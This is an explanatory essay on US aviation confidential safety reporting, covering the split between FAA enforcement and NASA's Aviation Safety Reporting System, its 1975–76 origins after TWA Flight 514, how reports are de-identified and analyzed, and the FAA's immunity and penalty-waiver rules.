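# Separating confidential safety reporting from enforcement in aviation

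## Who polices US aviation and what a safety report is

In confidential safety reporting, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers describe hazards and mistakes, often their own, to a body that keeps their names from the authority that could punish them. The best-known program is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) has run it since April 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, helps pay for it. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

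The FAA could collect such reports itself. They go to a research agency instead because of how the United States divides responsibility for aviation safety.

### The powers of the FAA, the NTSB and NASA

The FAA writes the safety rules, issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics and airlines need in order to work, and enforces the rules against certificate holders. It also operates the air traffic control system, so a pilot who reports a confusing instruction from a controller is usually reporting on the FAA's own operation as well as on the flight.

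According to the FAA's *Enforcement Actions*, the agency's lawyers can suspend a certificate for a fixed number of days, to discipline the holder and deter others, or indefinitely, until the holder shows that he or she meets the required standard. A more serious step is revocation, in which the FAA takes the certificate away because it has concluded that the holder is no longer qualified. The FAA can also seek a civil penalty, which is a fine that requires no criminal conviction. The fine generally runs from $1,100 to $75,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, depending on the rule and on who broke it. In ordinary aviation cases the FAA can itself assess up to $100,000 against an individual and up to $1.2 million against a company that is not a small business. Above those limits it must settle or refer the case to the Department of Justice, which can take it to a federal court.

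Many violations never reach legal enforcement. Under the agency's enforcement order, FAA staff choose among compliance action, administrative action and legal enforcement action. Compliance action is meant to fix the problem, for instance through counseling or extra training. Administrative action may be only a warning letter. Legal enforcement action includes suspensions, revocations and civil penalties. Someone who has just made a mistake cannot be sure how the FAA will respond.

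The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. It has about 400 employees and is led by five members whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. In 1974 Congress cut the board's remaining ties to the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, because the board's investigations sometimes concerned the FAA. The NTSB has no authority to regulate, as the transportation research magazine TR News noted, and it cannot begin a case against a pilot. But it hears appeals from people the FAA has punished, which it lists as part of its mission. A pilot whose certificate the FAA suspends can usually appeal first to an administrative law judge at the NTSB, then to the full board, and then to a federal court of appeals.

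NASA conducts research, including on aircraft and the people who fly them. It cannot write aviation rules, fine or suspend anyone, or grant immunity from the FAA's penalties. Its reporting staff cannot correct a hazard themselves and can only pass the information to an organization that can. William Reynard, then the director of NASA's reporting office, noted in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people often described the agency as an "honest broker" between the FAA and the aviation community.

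### Accidents, incidents and near misses

US law distinguishes accidents from incidents by the harm done. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines both terms and sets out what aircraft operators must tell the NTSB. An accident is an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. A broken arm counts as a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a finger does not. Damage is substantial if it impairs the aircraft's strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require a major repair. Dented skin, a damaged wingtip and the failure of a single engine do not count as substantial damage.

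An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operations. The category is broad, and includes events that frightened everyone aboard and events that only the crew noticed. The rule does not define "near miss", which ordinarily means an incident in which people narrowly escaped harm through luck or a late correction.

Near misses can become more frequent while total incidents fall. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be. Total incursions in the United States declined slightly in 2025, but the most severe ones rose by 44 percent, according to Ryan's (2026) report for the aviation news site AVweb, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*.

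Investigators have long studied accidents in great detail, so it is not obvious why anyone needs reports of lesser events. Reynard's answer was that investigators are generally good at establishing what happened in an accident and much weaker on why, particularly where the cause was human error. He gave three reasons:

- Accidents are rare, so researchers have few cases from which to learn.
- Pilots are usually the first to reach the scene of a crash, as he put it, and often cannot help afterward. The people who could explain a fatal decision tend to die of it.
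- Survivors have cause to be careful. An admission of error can carry ruinous legal and financial consequences, and fear of them distorts or delays what crew members tell investigators.

Most of these difficulties don't arise with incidents. They happen often, the crew survives, and the great majority lead to no claim for damages. Reynard had an interest in this argument because he ran the program it supported, and he based it on experience rather than a measured comparison, but its main point is still persuasive. Cockpit voice and flight data recorders make up for some of the testimony lost when a crew dies. They preserve what the pilots said and did, but investigators often have to guess the pilots' reasons.

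### A pilot's choice

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to climb to 10,000 feet. The captain, busy with a route change, mishears the number and sets 11,000. The aircraft reaches 10,600 feet before the first officer notices and the crew descends. No other aircraft is nearby, nobody is hurt, and the flight lands on time.

Others in aviation could learn from the captain's account why the error happened. Perhaps the controller gave two numbers in one transmission, the route change came at the busiest point of the climb, or the crew had been on duty for thirteen hours. Any of these could lead another crew to make the same error when there is traffic at 11,000 feet. A single report may look trivial, but Reynard's staff came to distrust that judgment because reports that seemed unimportant alone sometimes pointed to a real problem once analysts put them together.

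Safety reports sometimes reveal errors in documents without an accident investigation. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about the holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that waiting aircraft fly, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. According to NASA's record, an FAA office confirmed that the published chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, and said a correction should follow by October 5.

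The captain, however, has reasons to keep quiet. Departing from a controller's clearance without an emergency or another recognized excuse breaks FAA rules. The agency may settle for counseling after an honest mistake. But if it sees an unacceptable safety risk and rules out counseling, a pilot should expect suspension or revocation, according to *Enforcement Actions*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. For an airline captain, even a short suspension means weeks of not being allowed to do the job. The captain alone would run this risk, for a report that would mostly help strangers on other flights.

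If the captain stays silent, the FAA may never learn of the event. Operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, including an in-flight fire, a flight control failure and an airliner landing on a taxiway. They must also report some near-collisions, such as when the crew on an instrument flight must obey an alert from the onboard collision-avoidance system to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. They do not have to notify the NTSB of an ordinary altitude deviation. A controller might see this deviation on radar, and the FAA would then know that the aircraft had climbed 600 feet too high, but not that the captain had misheard a number.

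Opening a channel for reports does not by itself solve this. Reynard wrote that aviation had incident reporting programs from the early 1940s, but that they produced less than their founders had hoped, mainly because people hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could discipline them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the FAA's European counterpart, told the Flight Safety Foundation that even in mature organizations, people's decision to report depends more on trust and the consequences they expect than on whether a channel exists.

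### Forms of protection

Programs that try to change the captain's calculation combine a few distinct protections, and the terms for them are easy to confuse.

A report is confidential if the recipient knows who wrote it but does not disclose the name, and anonymous if nobody knows who wrote it. On NASA's paper form, the reporter's name and contact details go on a tear-off strip. According to the instructions reproduced in Johnson's *Incident Reporting Schemes*, the strip allows NASA staff to contact the reporter with questions. An analyst could therefore call the captain to ask exactly what the controller had said, which would not be possible if the report were anonymous.

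Confidential reports can later be made anonymous through de-identification, which removes names, companies, aircraft numbers and any other details that would show who was involved. For example, "a captain at Airline X, flight 212" becomes "an air carrier captain." According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, people will generally share what they know if their identities remain "confidential, and ultimately, anonymous." The promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities that investigate them.

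Reports may also be voluntary or mandatory. An operator that has a fire in flight must notify the NTSB and include the name of the pilot in command, if available. The captain who climbed too high would be reporting voluntarily. Where the FAA's own rules require a report, the federal regulation *14 CFR Part 13* allows the agency to use it in a civil penalty or certificate case, unless the particular rule forbids that. Reynard thought mandatory systems might bring in more reports, but that these could be superficial because the people writing them were unsure how the recipient would use them. In his experience, volunteers wrote more fully because they wanted someone to pursue the problem.

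The remaining two terms, use immunity and waiver of penalty, concern punishment. Use immunity is a promise that the enforcer will not use the report, or what it learns from the report, as evidence against the people involved. Under use immunity alone, the FAA could not cite the captain's letter, but it could prove the deviation from radar data and suspend the captain. A waiver of penalty, which Reynard and others call transactional immunity, is a promise not to fine or suspend a person who reported, even if other evidence proves the violation. Under a waiver, the FAA could still use the radar data to make a formal finding against the captain, but the captain would keep flying.

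People who report to NASA can have both protections. The FAA's *Business Rules* state that section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using their reports in enforcement (use immunity), except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA also waives the penalty for inadvertent violations, under several conditions. Reynard believed that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver but that use immunity was essential. This makes sense for a captain deciding whether to report, because without use immunity the report might be the only evidence against him or her. A captain who lacks only the waiver is no worse off reporting than staying silent.

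### Public access to reports

A reporter might also fear readers outside the FAA. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives any person a right to obtain federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The right is enforceable in court, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the law. NASA and the FAA are both federal agencies, so a journalist, an employer or a lawyer suing an airline can ask either of them for safety records. A signed confession in the files could harm a pilot even if the FAA never acted on it. De-identification removes much of that danger because an agency cannot release a name it no longer holds.

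The Associated Press once asked NASA for the results of a survey of pilots, a project separate from the reporting system. NASA refused, saying the data could affect public confidence in airlines and their "commercial welfare." The refusal caused an outcry and led to a congressional investigation and a hearing in October 2007, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*. NASA's stated reason was to protect the airlines, which is much harder to defend to passengers than secrecy that shields individual pilots and so encourages candor.

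Congress also allows the FAA to withhold safety information that people or companies provide voluntarily, but the agency must first issue an order explaining why the information deserves protection. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed to cover material that airlines, manufacturers, unions and others share through a joint government and industry group. The FAA argued that they would be reluctant to contribute if the public might see it. The agency made the order final on October 28, 2026. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the order excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse, and that it leaves NASA's system in place.

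An order of this kind keeps information from the public, but the FAA already has it. That may be enough for an airline worried about bad publicity, but it offers much less to a captain who is mainly worried about the FAA. For that captain, the important questions come before public disclosure, and they are who should receive the report and what the enforcer may do with it.

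## The FAA's own reporting program of 1975

In May 1975 the FAA began asking pilots and controllers to report their mistakes directly to it, and promised not to punish most of them. Less than a year later, NASA had taken over collecting the reports. The FAA had gathered reports under a similar promise only a few years earlier, so the handover does not prove that regulators are unable to collect such reports by promising leniency.

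### Earlier attempts

Reporting programs dated back to the early 1940s, and from 1959 the FAA invited pilots to report near midair collisions. In the 1960s Bobbie Allen pressed for a much wider program. Allen headed the Bureau of Safety at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents until the NTSB took over in 1967. He wanted people across the industry to be able to report incidents without being punished, so that computers could search the reports for common causes. At a Flight Safety Foundation seminar in Madrid in November 1966, he said that whenever anyone asked why this information did not reach the government, the answer was "fear of litigation; fear of regulation; fear of punitive action."

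Immunity from the FAA could address only the last of these. An airline that admitted a problem might still face a lawsuit or an expensive new rule. Allen moved to the NTSB and kept lobbying, but a December 1969 survey found that most of the airlines questioned had chosen not to take part. The project stalled, and Allen died in 1972.

The FAA had meanwhile tried immunity for one type of incident. On January 1, 1968, it began a one-year study of near midair collisions. In the circular announcing it, *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA conceded that many such events probably went unreported because the people involved feared enforcement, and that the reports it received sometimes lacked useful detail. It therefore promised to take no enforcement or other adverse action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed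 a violation. The promise covered the other pilot and the controller as well as the reporter, and it made no exception for recklessness.

The pilots had no confidentiality from the FAA itself. They were supposed to radio an air traffic facility at once so that controllers could identify the other aircraft. They were then supposed to send the FAA a signed form giving their name, address and pilot ratings. Pilots could tick a box to keep these details from the public.

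By December 1968 the FAA had called reporting under the policy "successful" in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) and extended the immunity for a year. Its 1969 circular of the same name extended the immunity again, to the end of 1971, so that the agency could measure the effect of changes it was making in response to the study. None of the three circulars gives the number of reports before or after the FAA promised immunity, so they don't show how much the immunity helped.

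The reports pointed to a real hazard. In July 1969 the FAA concluded that most of the dangerous near misses in 1968 had occurred in crowded airspace around large airports, where aircraft under air traffic control mixed with others flying by visual rules. The NTSB, however, found that most of the 38 midair collisions that year had happened in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Then in September 1969 an Allegheny Airlines jet and a small Piper collided near Fairland, Indiana, killing all 83 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB blamed weaknesses in air traffic control where controlled and visual traffic mixed, the same problem the FAA had identified from the near-miss reports two months earlier.

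The policy covered only near collisions. A captain who climbed 600 feet too high with no other aircraft nearby could not have used it.

### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 from Indianapolis, was heading for Washington National Airport when crosswinds forced it to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared the crew for the approach. The captain took this to mean the aircraft could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude for the final part of the approach, although the chart showed mountain peaks and a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet. The controller assumed the captain knew to stay high until past the mountains. According to *Secret is safe*, an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) article on the history of the NASA system, the crew discussed the proper altitude during a very bumpy descent. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of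 Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard.

The FAA soon issued a notice about assigned altitudes, followed by a rule requiring pilots to keep their assigned altitude until a controller gave them a new one or they were established on a published route.

Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the way into Dulles six weeks before the crash. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes a night approach in which the United pilots narrowly missed the mountain and discovered their error only after landing. *Early Warning*, a paper on the development of confidential reporting, describes a crew in good weather who saw the mountain and realized they had misread the chart. The accounts conflict on when the pilots realized their mistake, but in both they landed safely because of good weather or luck that the TWA crew did not have.

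The United pilots reported the event to their company's new internal reporting program, and United warned its other pilots. The warning did not reach TWA, and *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* states that other airlines were not informed.

It is less clear whether the FAA knew. NASA's paper explains only that no method existed for sharing the warning with other operators, and does not mention the FAA being told. Linda Connell, who directed the NASA system until early 2018, stated in a set of conference slides, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017), that the FAA had received the information at the time. Connell also told AOPA that the agency "said it didn't know what to do with the information." Both accounts could be true, since the FAA might have had the warning but no routine for passing it on. However, Connell was describing events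 from four decades earlier, and it is odd that NASA's earlier paper would leave out such a damaging detail.

The United pilots had told their employer, but their warning did not reach TWA because nobody had the job of collecting such reports from one airline and sending the lesson to all the others. Fear of punishment had not held the warning back, and a promise of immunity alone would not have been enough to get it to TWA.

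### The FAA's offer

The FAA was under political pressure around the time of the crash. In late December 1974 a House subcommittee criticized the agency as sluggish and too solicitous of the aviation industry. The Secretary of Transportation appointed a task force to examine the FAA's safety work, and the FAA's administrator, Alexander Butterfield, resigned in March 1975. The NTSB had also recommended an incident reporting system after investigating the crash, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

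James Dow, the FAA's acting administrator, announced the Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) on April 8, 1975, which would begin on May 1. The task force commended the FAA for the program on April 30, before anyone had used it. Dow was the task force's executive secretary, so the commendation was not very independent.

The ASRP was the first of the FAA's immunity programs to cover more than near midair collisions. According to the FAA chronology reproduced in Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson*, pilots and controllers who filed a timely report would be immune from disciplinary action. Reynard adds that the waiver covered other people involved in the incident. It excluded accidents, criminal offenses, reckless operation, gross negligence and willful misconduct. The captain who misheard an altitude would probably have qualified.

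This offer was generous, but it was weaker than the 1968 promise in two ways. First, the FAA reserved the right to take corrective or remedial action where safety required it, whereas in 1968 it had given up remedial as well as disciplinary action. Second, the new exclusions depended on judgment. If a pilot missed a controller's call, the pilot might consider it an ordinary lapse while an inspector considered it gross negligence. The FAA would decide, possibly after reading the pilot's own account.

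### Why pilots and controllers held back

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main airline pilots' union, was skeptical from the start. It wanted a third party to process the reports and protect their confidentiality. Connell summarized the union's message to the FAA as "if you want a system, you cannot be the recipient of the information." Reynard likewise wrote that the misgivings were about an enforcement agency collecting and using sensitive reports, and that they persisted despite the FAA's promise not to use a report against its author.

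Controllers had another reason for caution, because the FAA was their employer and relations had been poor for years. In 1969 the agency had suspended 80 controllers after a mass sick-out over pay and conditions. In May 1975 their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, obtained a contractual guarantee that the new program would include them.

The program seems to have attracted almost no reports. AOPA says it had received none after six months. This figure should be treated with caution because it comes from an article written more than forty years later. Six months from May 1 also runs to the beginning of November, and by then the FAA had already agreed to hand the work to NASA, which probably discouraged people from reporting to the FAA.

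### The agreement with NASA

NASA was a natural candidate because it had no power over anyone's certificate and the pilots' union had proposed it. Its Ames Research Center in California also had a branch studying human factors, meaning how people perform and make mistakes when they work with machines and one another. According to AOPA, staff there had started work on a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modeled on a military one known by the pun "any mouse."

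Reynard wrote that NASA also saw a unique benefit to its research in continuing access to the human-factors data in the reports. Researchers studying why experienced crews misread charts or misheard instructions would have a steady supply of first-hand accounts from real flights. This gave NASA a reason unrelated to enforcement to read the reports closely.

The FAA and NASA signed their agreement on August 15, 1975, three and a half months after the FAA's program began. NASA would receive, de-identify and analyze the reports, and give the results to the FAA and the rest of the aviation community. Reynard quotes a further commitment that the FAA would not seek information that might identify reporters or the people they named, and that NASA would not release such information to the FAA.

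The FAA kept a waiver of penalties as part of the new system. Connell credited Dow with insisting on strong immunity despite a "significant bureaucratic battle." Yet Reynard notes that the aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver. If he is right, the FAA volunteered leniency to people who mainly wanted someone other than the FAA to receive the reports.

The new system opened on April 15, 1976. NASA researchers Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) wrote that it received 1,464 reports in its first three months.

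### Was the FAA's role the problem?

The program probably failed because the FAA would hold the reports, which led people to trust the promise less than its terms deserved. The union's objection and Reynard's remark about the waiver support this explanation, as does the contrast between the lack of reports in 1975 and the response to NASA a few months later.

The near-midair-collision study is the best evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The FAA held those reports too, with names and signatures, and still judged the reporting successful, perhaps because near collisions are unusually easy to report. Each pilot may believe the other was at fault, and a frightened crew strongly wants the problem fixed. Admitting a mistake that nobody else noticed is much harder. The 1968 promise also had no exclusions for the FAA to interpret. But the FAA itself judged the study a success,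 and without counts, that may mean only that it received enough reports to analyze.

The comparison with NASA's program is also inconclusive, because the confidentiality arrangements and the people analyzing the reports changed along with the recipient. NASA also had months to prepare and to win over unions and other groups, whose representatives it credits with much of the system's acceptance. The FAA's program had little more than three months before the agency agreed to replace it. With more time and a few well-publicized cases in which it kept its word, the FAA might have persuaded some pilots to report, but the program ended before it had built such a record.

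I think the most defensible conclusion is narrower.

 

A pilot who reported to the FAA had to trust it to interpret the exclusions fairly and to stand by a policy it could change, as it did when it narrowed the waiver in 1979. Reporting to NASA required less trust in the FAA, because the FAA would not see the pilot's name on the report.

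## How NASA handles a report

NASA keeps the pilot's name just long enough for its analysts to ask questions. It then mails the name back, because the pilot wants it gone as soon as possible.

### Arrival and screening

The captain who climbed 600 feet too high can report on NASA's website or by mail, using either a printed form or a pre-addressed one from a crew room. For 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 reports, only 240 of them on paper, according to its *Supporting Statement*, written to renew the White House budget office's permission to collect them. Airlines forward most of the rest after their employees have reported to the company.

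The form takes about half an hour to complete. Reporters give details of the aircraft, the weather, the airspace and their own qualifications, then describe what happened. Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, called this narrative the most vivid part of a report. The captain can use it to explain how the wrong altitude was set and how the first officer caught it.

Staff stamp each report with the date and time it arrived. The captain needs that stamp because the FAA waives penalties only for people who report within ten days. Two analysts read the report within five working days, assign it to broad categories and decide how to process it. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA puts their combined experience at more than 600 years.

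Screening also identifies reports of accidents and crimes, which the promise of confidentiality does not cover. Reynard says that in the mid-1990s a lawyer with an aviation background read the incoming reports. NASA sent accounts of crimes to the Department of Justice and accounts of accidents to the NTSB, both with the reporter's name attached. It then told the reporter where the account had gone and why the protection no longer applied.

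If the captain's descent had thrown a flight attendant to the floor and broken her arm, the event would have been an accident and the report would have gone to the NTSB. Reporters cannot always tell whether an event will count as an accident before they file, because, as Connell noted, the FAA or NTSB may not have classified it by the time the ten days run out. The usual advice is "When in doubt, fill it out." This is sensible for most people, but someone who guesses wrong may lose the confidentiality they expected.

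### Removing the name

If the captain's account leaves something unclear, an analyst may call the captain. The captain might recall that the controller gave a new heading and a new altitude in the same transmission, and the analyst would add this to the record. Reynard thought these calls helped both sides learn from an event and built rapport between them.

NASA then returns the identification strip from the top of the form. It keeps no paper or electronic copy of the strip's details, so the captain should keep the strip as proof of having reported on time. In Reynard's time the envelope also held two blank forms, a letter of thanks, the latest safety newsletter and, where possible, a short personal note from the analyst. He thought few things were as frustrating as volunteering an account to a government body that had asked for it and hearing nothing back.

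Analysts also take identifying details out of the account itself. Removing indirect clues takes the most judgment, because an account of the only evening flight into a small airport could identify the crew without naming them.

If someone requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act before this work is finished, NASA withholds the author's name under the act's exemptions for internal deliberations and personal privacy. Once the work is finished, staff can retrieve the report only by a number that cannot be traced to its author.

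Connell wrote that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in 23 years and more than 470,000 reports. She worked for the agency and was describing its own record, but pilots' unions would have had every reason to publicize a case in which the FAA punished someone after a leak from NASA.

### Coding the account

When a report gets full analysis, an analyst writes a synopsis and codes the event so that researchers can search for it. Reynard described analysts recording factors that made the event possible or were associated with it, as well as "recovery" factors, which kept the incident from becoming an accident. In the captain's case, the crowded radio transmission might go in the first group and the first officer's alertness in the second.

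If the first officer and the controller also report the climb, analysts combine the accounts into one record. After a final check that the coding is accurate, the record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

Because NASA destroys the original report, its promise of confidentiality is much easier to believe. But a researcher who doubts an analyst's summary years later cannot compare it with the original, or ask NASA to call the person who filed it again.

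### Which reports get full analysis

Most reports never reach the public database. NASA broadly categorizes every report, but its analysts choose which ones to code in detail. When Connell was director, she told the news organization InvestigateWest that NASA fully processed only about 20 percent of reports. About ten part-time experts read the reports.

Her earlier figures give a similar share. NASA received 34,348 reports in 1998, and its database held 8,402 incidents for that year, or roughly one for every four reports. The share of reports included in the database was probably somewhat higher, because one incident can combine several reports.

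NASA's recent publications do not give a current share, but the workload has grown from about 400 reports a month at the start to about 8,841 a month by 2023. The number of reports fell during the pandemic, to 65,656 in 2020. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports in all, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labor. At the volume NASA expected in 2025, that is about $24 per report. That is not enough to pay a retired airline captain to study, code and check every report, let alone call the people who submitted them.

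NASA might well only categorize the captain's report, because it describes a small altitude deviation with no other aircraft nearby. NASA could still count the report, but the explanation about the crowded transmission could be lost with the original. Reynard's staff distrusted such judgments, but analysts have so little money per report that they have to make them within days.

### Why analysts do not verify reports

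Analysts may question the person who filed a report, but according to Reynard, NASA's mandate prohibits them from contacting anyone else to confirm or refute the account, and the agency could not afford to investigate incidents anyway. The rule also protects confidentiality, because if an analyst asked the control center about the captain's climb, FAA employees would learn that someone had reported it and could probably work out who.

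Because NASA does not investigate reports, it does not know whether the captain's account is right. The captain may misremember the controller's words or leave out an embarrassing distraction in the cockpit. A recording of the radio exchange might show what the controller said, but requesting it would amount to an investigation.

A second report on the same event can help, but controllers seldom provide one. In February 2026, they sent 266 of the 8,846 reports NASA received, while airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695. Connell attributed the controllers' low numbers to their different disciplinary rules, which gave them less to gain from the FAA's waiver. So when a pilot and a controller misunderstand each other, the database is more likely to contain the pilot's version.

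Whoever receives a warning from NASA has to check it. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about procedures on the ramp, the area around the gates, at the airport in Charlotte, North Carolina. The airport reviewed the matter and concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew incorrect instructions. It then worked with its controllers on giving accurate ones.

That review succeeded without the reporter's name, but others may be harder because an airport or FAA office cannot interview an unknown pilot to find out which sign was confusing or where the aircraft was. In the 1990s, an evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that the process of sending warnings needed improvement. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* described the limits imposed by confidentiality and immunity as an overriding factor in how far that process could improve.

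### What NASA sends out

When a hazard needs prompt attention, NASA issues a de-identified warning called an Alert Bulletin. For less pressing matters, it issues a For Your Information notice. Staff send both to organizations that could correct the problem, such as an FAA office or an airport, and discuss some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. In Reynard's time, NASA and the FAA spoke every two weeks.

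Few reports lead to a warning. From 2014 through 2023, NASA issued 1,556 alerts, about one for every 600 reports it received. The most common subjects were airport condition and maintenance (389 alerts) and aircraft systems (295). The pace has since risen from about 13 alerts a month to about 26, and by April 2026 the total since 1976 had passed 8,150. NASA has not explained the increase, which could reflect more hazards, more attentive screening or a lower threshold for issuing an alert.

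NASA can argue for action on a warning but cannot order it. In 2023 it told Los Angeles International Airport about confusing markings near a runway. An airport representative replied that the area met the required standards, but accepted that the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. The airport promised to repaint and enlarge the X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge.

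NASA has some influence. Reynard described people asking for its data when a safety improvement was close to acceptance but needed a little more support. They valued the data partly because NASA had no stake in the dispute. An airline might dismiss a union's complaint about a procedure more easily than similar accounts from pilots at several companies.

NASA's other products mostly serve people who want to learn from many reports at once:

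| Product | What it provides | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Quick responses | Analysis within two to ten business days, generally for government agencies and Congress | 145 through 2023 |
| Search requests | Relevant reports that NASA staff find for airlines, agencies, journalists and others | 7,632 through 2023 |
| Online database | De-identified reports that anyone can search | More than 420,000 searches from 2006 to April 2026 |
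| Focused studies | Research on a single topic, such as the turbulence behind large aircraft | 64 through 2023 |
| CALLBACK | A monthly newsletter of report excerpts and lessons | 555 issues from 1979 to April 2026 |

The CALLBACK newsletter is the simplest way for the captain's experience to reach other pilots. It had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023, and readers can benefit without waiting for a new rule or a repainted runway. A pilot who reads about a misheard altitude may take more care the next time a controller gives two numbers together. The newsletter also gives pilots at different airlines a shared source of warnings, which they lacked before the 1974 crash.

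### The regulator pays

NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* explains that the FAA funds the system. NASA pays a contractor to process the reports. The first contractor was the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization that set up an office next to NASA's Ames Research Center. By the mid-1990s, Battelle was doing most of the processing and database research.

Connell described an advisory subcommittee of aviation industry representatives, which gave users a forum for discussing safety incidents with the government. NASA also sets its research agenda with government and industry safety organizations.

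The FAA funds NASA's handling of the reports, but the funding does not give the FAA access to names, which it agreed not to seek and which NASA does not keep for long.

The FAA's funding has also not kept NASA from telling the FAA about problems in its own operations. Of the 1,556 alerts from 2014 through 2023, 296 concerned air traffic control procedures, operations or equipment. The funding could still influence NASA in less obvious ways, such as softer wording or a study that nobody proposes because the FAA would dislike it.

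The FAA has more influence over how much NASA can do with the reports. In August 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government bodies on management, published a largely favorable review of the system. The Flight Safety Foundation, whose chairman had served on the review's advisory panel, republished it as a special report that November.

The following March, NASA's outside safety advisers warned that a lack of money was undermining a program they considered valuable. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1995) found that reports had nearly doubled since 1988 while the budget had stayed flat. Staff had become more productive, but they were still analyzing a smaller share of incidents in detail. NASA had also been unable to develop an affordable way to distribute warnings electronically or a program to encourage wider use of the system. The panel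 urged NASA and the FAA to restore the system's full capacity for analysis.

The panel gave no figures for the decline, and Connell's later counts do not clearly show one. They put about one incident in the database for every five reports in both 1988 and 1994. Analysts may have kept up the number of entries by giving each less attention. The money problem continued, and Connell told InvestigateWest that the system had been "flat-funded since 1997", even as the number of reports reached new records.

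Underfunding can have much the same result for a reporter as deliberate suppression, because a report that nobody has time to analyze is unlikely to change anything. But there is no sign that the FAA held back money to suppress embarrassing reports, and agencies often underfund useful programs without any such motive.

In 2025 some users feared that the government would close the system. On May 5 NASA (2025) published a notice asking the public whether collecting the reports was necessary and had practical value. The Trump administration was cutting programs across the government, and Cowing (2025), in *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed?*, took the notice as a sign that the reporting system might be cut too. Two days later NASA told him it was a routine renewal under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that governs federal information collection. Wiles, in *NASA seeks input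 on aviation safety program*, reported that NASA had given the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association the same assurance.

The notice drew 640 comments, which NASA summarized as overwhelmingly supportive. People who comment on such notices are not typical of all pilots, but their response suggests that closing the system would meet organized opposition. In September NASA told the White House budget office that the program had "no foreseeable end-date". The system reached its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026.

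Some commenters wanted NASA to do more with the reports it already receives, for example by identifying trends and telling pilots about them. One suggested using large language models to summarize reports and find safety issues. Another warned that automated processing would harm safety unless NASA could guarantee that nobody could trace a report to its author. NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering improved processing techniques and a form better suited to phones, if they could find the resources.

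## The limited immunity from FAA penalties

NASA can keep a pilot's name from the FAA, but the FAA can still learn about a mistake from radar, a controller or an inspector. The FAA has therefore made two separate promises to people who report, one limiting the evidence it may use against them and the other limiting the penalties it may impose.

### The regulation and the circular

The first promise, use immunity, is a regulation. Section 91.25, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, bars the agency from using reports to NASA, or any "information derived therefrom," in enforcement. If NASA warned the FAA about confusing clearances at one control center, and an inspector worked out that the warning came from the captain who climbed 600 feet too high, the inspector could not build a case on it. The rule sets no deadline for reporting. Except for accidents and crimes, it protects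 reports of deliberate violations as fully as reports of honest mistakes.

The second promise, the waiver of penalty, appears in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of a "constructive attitude" and will not fine the person or suspend a certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
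- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

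The previous version of the circular, issued in 2011, introduced the alternative starting date for the ten days. The law firm Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics* pointed out that mechanics stood to benefit, since they may not discover a faulty repair until weeks after signing for it.

Even when all four conditions hold, the FAA can make a formal finding of violation, which disqualifies the person from the waiver for five years. Pilots can send NASA any number of reports without losing eligibility, because only a finding triggers the five-year disqualification.

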